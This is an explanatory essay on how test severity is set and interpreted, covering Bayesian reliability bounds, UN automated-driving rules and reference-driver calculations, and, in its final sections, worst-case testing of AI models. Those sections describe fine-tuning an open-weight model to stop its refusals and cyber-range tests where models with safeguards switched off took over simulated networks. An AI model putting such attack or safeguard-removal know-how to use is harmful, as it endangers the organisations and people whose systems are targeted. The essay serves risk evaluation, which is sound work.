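An assessor may be fairly sure, but not certain, that the conditions of use are no harder than those of the test. Conservative Bayesian inference can include such partial beliefs. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. Many prior distributions fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that, combined with the test results, gives the claim the least support. Bishop and colleagues set out an early version of this method in 2011, and the calculations for driverless fleets described earlier use the same approach.

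Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure probability is at most $b$ and already has confidence $a$ that it is no more than some much smaller value $\varepsilon$. The worst prior puts probability $a$ on $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ passes, the assessor can be confident in the claim to at least

$$C = \frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-b)^n}.$$

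With $a = 0.9$, this reaches 95% after about $0.75/b$ passes, compared with $3/b$ from the zero-failure formula.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 winter passes provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer passes.

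The ratio bound would give a very different answer if the share of difficult situations were the only change. Easier situations would rise from 86% to 91% of use, so $S$ would be 1.06 and the 1,000 winter passes would count as about 945 summer ones. The figure of 120 is much lower because it allows for the possibility that something else has changed too. Summer could bring low sun or more cyclists, for example, and neither shows up in the share of difficult situations. An assessor with measurements that rule out such changes can therefore give the winter record much more weight than one who relies on a general belief that summer is easier.

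Zhao and colleagues explain why this kind of evidence can seem worse than none. Their fleet needed more miles in a second city than in the first, although the second was probably safer, so an assessor might wonder why they shouldn't ignore the first city and start again. The first city required fewer miles because the assessor already had strong confidence in the car's safety there, while for the second city the assessor had only the comparison between the two.

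### Cautious use of incomplete records

Even the worst prior can still give too optimistic an answer if the records leave out something important. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show this for a program that monitors a driverless car and intervenes when it detects danger. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. A detailed log records which kind of failure occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed.

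Both logs give the same result until the monitor fails, but after one failure they can differ greatly. In one hypothetical case, the assessor begins with 90% confidence that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. To return to 95% confidence, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions with the coarse log, but about 10 trillion with the detailed log.

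These numbers are far beyond any practical test, but the thousandfold difference shows that the coarse log can make the evidence look much better than it is. Suppose the failure was an unnecessary intervention. A sceptic could believe that a good monitor almost never intervenes unnecessarily and that nearly all its rare failures are missed dangers. To the sceptic, the failure would then be strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. The sceptic cannot make this argument from the coarse log, because it doesn't record which kind of failure occurred.

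The figure of 10 trillion depends on assuming that even a good monitor has at least a tiny chance of making each kind of mistake. If the assessor assumes only that the total failure probability is above zero, the sceptic can believe that a good monitor never intervenes unnecessarily. One unnecessary intervention then reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of passes can restore it. The sceptic's belief is extreme, and the result probably reflects how little the assessor has assumed more than how dangerous the monitor is. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe this kind of conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior depends on the data, the statistical model and the claim.

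When a log doesn't record failure types, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. With two failures there are three combinations: two unnecessary interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. Recording the type of each failure during testing is safer still, but can be difficult. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the tester has to work out what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation.

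The method is also sensitive to whether test results are independent. Salako and Muhammad tried a model in which one result can affect the chances of the next. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rose at first as passes accumulated but eventually fell towards zero. A very long run of passes can mean that the monitor is reliable or that easy conditions have lasted a long time. Testers of reactor protection software can largely avoid this problem, because the software returns to the same initial state after each shutdown. A car on the road has no such reset, so a thousand consecutive decisions on a quiet motorway may provide little more evidence than a single test.

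## How regulators and AI developers set severity

Regulators approving a new car and developers releasing a language model often don't know the operating distribution well enough to estimate a failure rate in use from test results. Many set severity by an outside standard instead. Vehicle regulators expect a car to avoid the crashes a competent driver could avoid, and excuse the others. Developers worried about misuse try to make their tests at least as demanding as what a capable attacker could do.

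### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for systems that do all the driving themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026) records that twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for the Global Technical Regulation and three abstained. The forum also adopted UN Regulation 185, which has the same technical requirements. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that countries that apply a UN Regulation are bound by it and recognise one another's approvals, whereas a Global Technical Regulation has no force until a country writes it into its own law.

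Section 3.1 of the draft published in January 2026 requires a system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, quotes this wording and objects that the draft gives no objective way to measure it. The system must also pose no unreasonable risk. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the aim as preventing deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

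These two conditions limit severity in different ways. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), written for an earlier UN regulation, proposes measurable definitions of both. A situation is reasonably foreseeable if the chance of meeting it in real life exceeds a threshold, and a collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver would avoid it. Foreseeability depends on $P$, while preventability depends on physics and on the driver chosen as the benchmark.

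A threshold for foreseeability can exclude much of the risk from a test. In the three-class example, a regulator who ignored anything rarer than 1 in 1,000 would leave out the extreme class, which accounts for nearly two thirds of failures in use. The result also depends on how finely the regulator divides the situations, so a threshold means little until someone has fixed the list of situations. Hard situations make up 0.99% of use, well above the threshold, but if the regulator split them into a hundred equally common kinds, each would make up about 0.01% and fall below it.

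The rules cover ordinary traffic, situations with a risk of imminent collision, and faults in the system or the vehicle, which the accompanying guidance calls nominal, critical and failure situations. A manufacturer therefore needs severe tests as well as ordinary ones. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements, so the manufacturer has to decide how hard the critical situations should be and justify that choice.

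The defence is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads because no single validation method is sufficient (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Simulation can produce many dangerous situations cheaply, track tests can check whether the simulated car behaves like the real one, and road tests show how the system copes with ordinary traffic. Regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and they can also run their own tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let them choose situations inside, at the edge of, or outside the conditions the system is designed for.

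According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a Japanese delegate told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass/fail tests. Developers therefore have no fixed list of tests to prepare for, but two manufacturers can meet the same standard with tests of different severity. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets a manufacturer compare the system with a reference driver, judge its behaviour directly, or do both, with no presumption that any of these approaches is better.

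### Working out one cut-in

UN Regulation 157, an older and narrower rule that also uses a reference driver, has been in force since 2021. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway, at first only up to 60 kilometres per hour. It separates preventable from unpreventable collisions "based on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes this wording and notes that the regulation sets benchmarks for three types of situation, including another car cutting in.

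The regulation's basic driver model starts the clock when the centre of the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so the total reaction time $t$ is 1.15 seconds. Braking then builds up over $\tau = 0.6$ seconds to a limit of 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or $a = 7.6$ metres per second squared. If the other car keeps a constant speed and the gap is closing at speed $v$, the driver needs a gap of at least

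$$D = v\left(t + \frac{\tau}{2}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{a\tau^2}{24}.$$

The first term is the distance lost while the driver reacts and the braking force builds up, and the second is the distance needed to slow to the other car's speed under full braking. The last term is a correction of about 11 centimetres, because the car slows a little while the braking force builds up.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour when a car travelling at 24 kilometres per hour cuts in front of it. The gap closes at 36 kilometres per hour, or 10 metres per second. The first term is 14.5 metres and the second is 6.6 metres, so the benchmark driver needs a gap of about 21 metres. If the automated car crashes, the collision counts as preventable if the gap was 22 metres but not if it was 20 metres.

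A computer could react faster than the benchmark driver. The table compares the two, assuming for illustration that both have the same brakes and that the computer starts braking after 0.3 seconds.

| Closing speed | Gap the benchmark driver needs | Gap a computer with a 0.3-second reaction needs |
|---|---|---|
| 18 km/h | 8.8 m | 4.5 m |
| 36 km/h | 21.0 m | 12.5 m |
| 54 km/h | 36.5 m | 23.7 m |

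With a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 36 kilometres per hour, the benchmark driver would hit the other car while closing at about 33 kilometres per hour, and the computer would avoid it with 2.5 metres to spare. A system that crashed here would have done no worse than the benchmark, although a well-designed machine would have avoided the crash.

The 21-metre boundary is inexact because it shifts by 2 metres for every 0.2 seconds of reaction time, and drivers' reaction times differ by more than that. *A Quantitative Method* therefore uses random simulations of the driver to give each situation a probability of collision, where earlier work gave a yes or no. The boundary also assumes good grip. On a road with half the grip, the same driver would need about 27.6 metres, so more collisions would count as unpreventable in more dangerous conditions.

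A careful driver would slow down on such a road before anyone cut in, but the driver in the basic model reacts only after the other car has started to move across. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes two models in the regulation, this one and the Fuzzy Safety Model. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) explains that the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes gently early on to avoid an emergency stop later. The choice of driver model can change the verdict considerably, as it did in the CARS experiment.

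According to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), the body that runs approval tests under Regulation 157 chooses speeds and other details to cover collisions that the system must avoid and, where applicable, some that it is not expected to avoid. For the latter, the tester can still check whether the system makes the impact less severe.

### Excusing what a machine could avoid

Critics can object that a human benchmark allows for human weaknesses that machines don't have. A computer doesn't need 1.15 seconds to detect a car and brake, and its sensors can cover all directions at once. If regulators excuse every crash that a person would also have had, manufacturers gain nothing at approval by doing better. Two systems that avoid every crash a person could avoid would both pass, even if one also avoided half of the others.

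The objection is stronger when the benchmark driver considers only the last few seconds. Drivers can avoid many emergencies by leaving more room or slowing near a queue of traffic, and a test that begins with the emergency can't show whether the system would have avoided it. The European Transport Safety Council similarly welcomed the European Union's requirement that vehicles anticipate danger, but criticised the lack of any explicit assessment of whether they do.

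Carmakers reply that some limit is unavoidable. Under the January draft of the UN rules, a system's driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", with no exceptions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that no driving system could meet an absolute ban, because sensors can be blocked, road users are unpredictable and cars need distance to stop. It prefers a standard of no unreasonable risk, which allows that some collisions may be unavoidable even when the system works properly. The failure searches described earlier support part of this argument, since they produced many unavoidable crashes.

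A human driver is also a practical benchmark because it stays fixed and people can understand it. A benchmark based on the best available machine would change with every new model, so a manufacturer couldn't know in advance what it had to achieve. The UN standard is a minimum, and Sidley quotes a further requirement that a system "shall aim to mitigate" the severity of a collision it cannot avoid.

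This reply justifies using a human benchmark to decide whether to approve a car, but not to decide which crashes to count afterwards. In the three-class example, suppose the benchmark driver could not have avoided half of the failures in extreme situations. About 21 failures per million situations would then be preventable, but the people in the car would still experience all 31. A regulator who recorded only the preventable failures would underestimate the danger by about a third and have no data to check whether the benchmark was too lenient.

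The UN working group has discussed how its guidance should handle this. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop listing "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, because some collisions are unavoidable or not the system's fault. This would affect only one category of report, and the draft has other categories for crashes that cause injuries or leave a vehicle needing a tow. Under another proposal, manufacturers would analyse the root cause of every collision involving the system during approval testing. If the system contributed, they would have to show that they had dealt with the cause. This is stricter than the cut-in calculation, because a system can contribute to a collision that the benchmark driver would also have had.

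### A standard driving test

Researchers at Virginia Tech have tried to make the comparison with human drivers more systematic. In a 2026 study in *Nature Communications*, they built a small set of test cases from recordings of ordinary people driving. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, they drew about 300,000 short segments, covering roughly 31,000 miles, from a database of 33 million miles. They weighted dangerous moments differently from everyday driving, then reduced the collection to the cases most representative and most relevant to safety. A system's results on these cases can be compared with the human average.

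The weighting is necessary because dangerous moments are rare. According to a European Commission presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, data from the same recording programme include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A plain random sample of 31,000 miles would contain one or two of those crashes and about five near-crashes, far too few to compare a machine with people. The tester therefore has to add dangerous cases to the sample and correct for them, as in importance sampling.

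The human average is also an easier standard than the UN's competent and careful driver, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. A system could match the average on the Virginia Tech cases and still fall short of the UN standard.

Feng Guo, one of the study's authors, warns that early comparisons between automated cars and people may have selection bias, because companies choose safe places for their first deployments. He recommends putting the automated system in the kinds of situations an ordinary human driver faces. The insurance institute's study of Waymo removed part of this bias by comparing the cars with human drivers in the same locations, but that comparison covers only places where the cars already operate. A standard test can also include situations from places the company has avoided, though only in simulation or on a track.

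The researchers suggest that industry could eventually share a library of test cases. This would make results from different companies much easier to compare. But developers could tune their systems to a published library, and a good score would then be weaker evidence of how those systems handle situations outside it, such as the one that trapped Autoware at the small roundabout. A regulator could reduce this problem by keeping some cases secret and replacing them regularly.

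### What a capable attacker could do

A competent driver is a poor benchmark when someone wants the system to cause harm. People who misuse a language model choose their own prompts and can keep trying. If the model is open-weight, they can also download its parameters and continue training it, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall the copies. Testing only the model as released would therefore understate the risk.

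Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it tested how capable a well-equipped attacker could make the larger one in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in both areas. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release the model.

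The reasoning depends on the test attack being at least as effective as any later one. If a skilled team with plenty of computing power can't make the model dangerous, someone with less of both probably can't either. This assumption is safer than the similar one about pushing a walking robot, where a weaker push sometimes did more harm. Extra resources should not make an attack less effective, because the attacker can leave them unused.

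Future attackers are harder to test for, because the parameters stay available for years while training methods improve and computing gets cheaper. A model that withstood one team in 2025 could fail against a later attack, as the defended versions of KataGo did. The comparison with o3 and with existing open models also measures only how much risk a release adds, so a release that added none would pass even if the existing models were already dangerous.

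### An undefended network

UK AISI uses a similar approach to measure how well models can attack computer systems. It builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated company networks, and lets a model try to break in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

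Several conditions favoured the attacker. The models had their safeguards off, so they didn't refuse to attack. No one was defending the network, so nobody would notice an intrusion and shut it down. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended.

A model's failure is more informative when the test conditions favour the model. If a model with its safeguards off can't take over an unmonitored network, it is unlikely to take over one defended by an alert security team. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure was therefore reassuring at the time. The same failure against a defended network would have been less reassuring, because the defenders might have stopped a model that could otherwise have succeeded.

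How reassuring failed test runs are also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt. Ten test runs would all fail about 60% of the time, but an attacker who tried 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. At $168 per attempt, 100 attempts would cost less than $17,000. To rule out success by such an attacker, a tester needs either many more runs or a much stronger attack than the one expected in use.

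The later models' success shows that they have the ability to take over such a network, which is why UK AISI says the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both. It does not show how often they would cause harm in defended networks. For an attempt in real use to succeed, the attacker has to get round the model's safeguards, gain a first foothold in the network, and complete the attack before anyone stops it. If $s$, $e$ and $d$ are the chances of these steps, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of success per attempt is

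$$s \times e \times d.$$

The test set $s$ to 1 by switching the safeguards off, supplied the foothold, and measured the final step with no defenders. Suppose in real use attackers get past the safeguards 1% of the time, gain a foothold in 10% of those cases, and then escape the defenders in 20% of the cases that remain. One attempt in 5,000 would succeed. If the chances were 50%, 50% and 80%, one in five would succeed. Success in every completed run on the undefended network is consistent with both rates.

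The amount of harm also depends on how many people try and what they attack, so even a correct success rate would not be enough to calculate it. UK AISI could measure $d$ by running the same models against a network with active defenders, and developers could estimate $s$ by having red-teamers attack the safeguards separately. The number of attempts can be measured only by monitoring real use and incidents.
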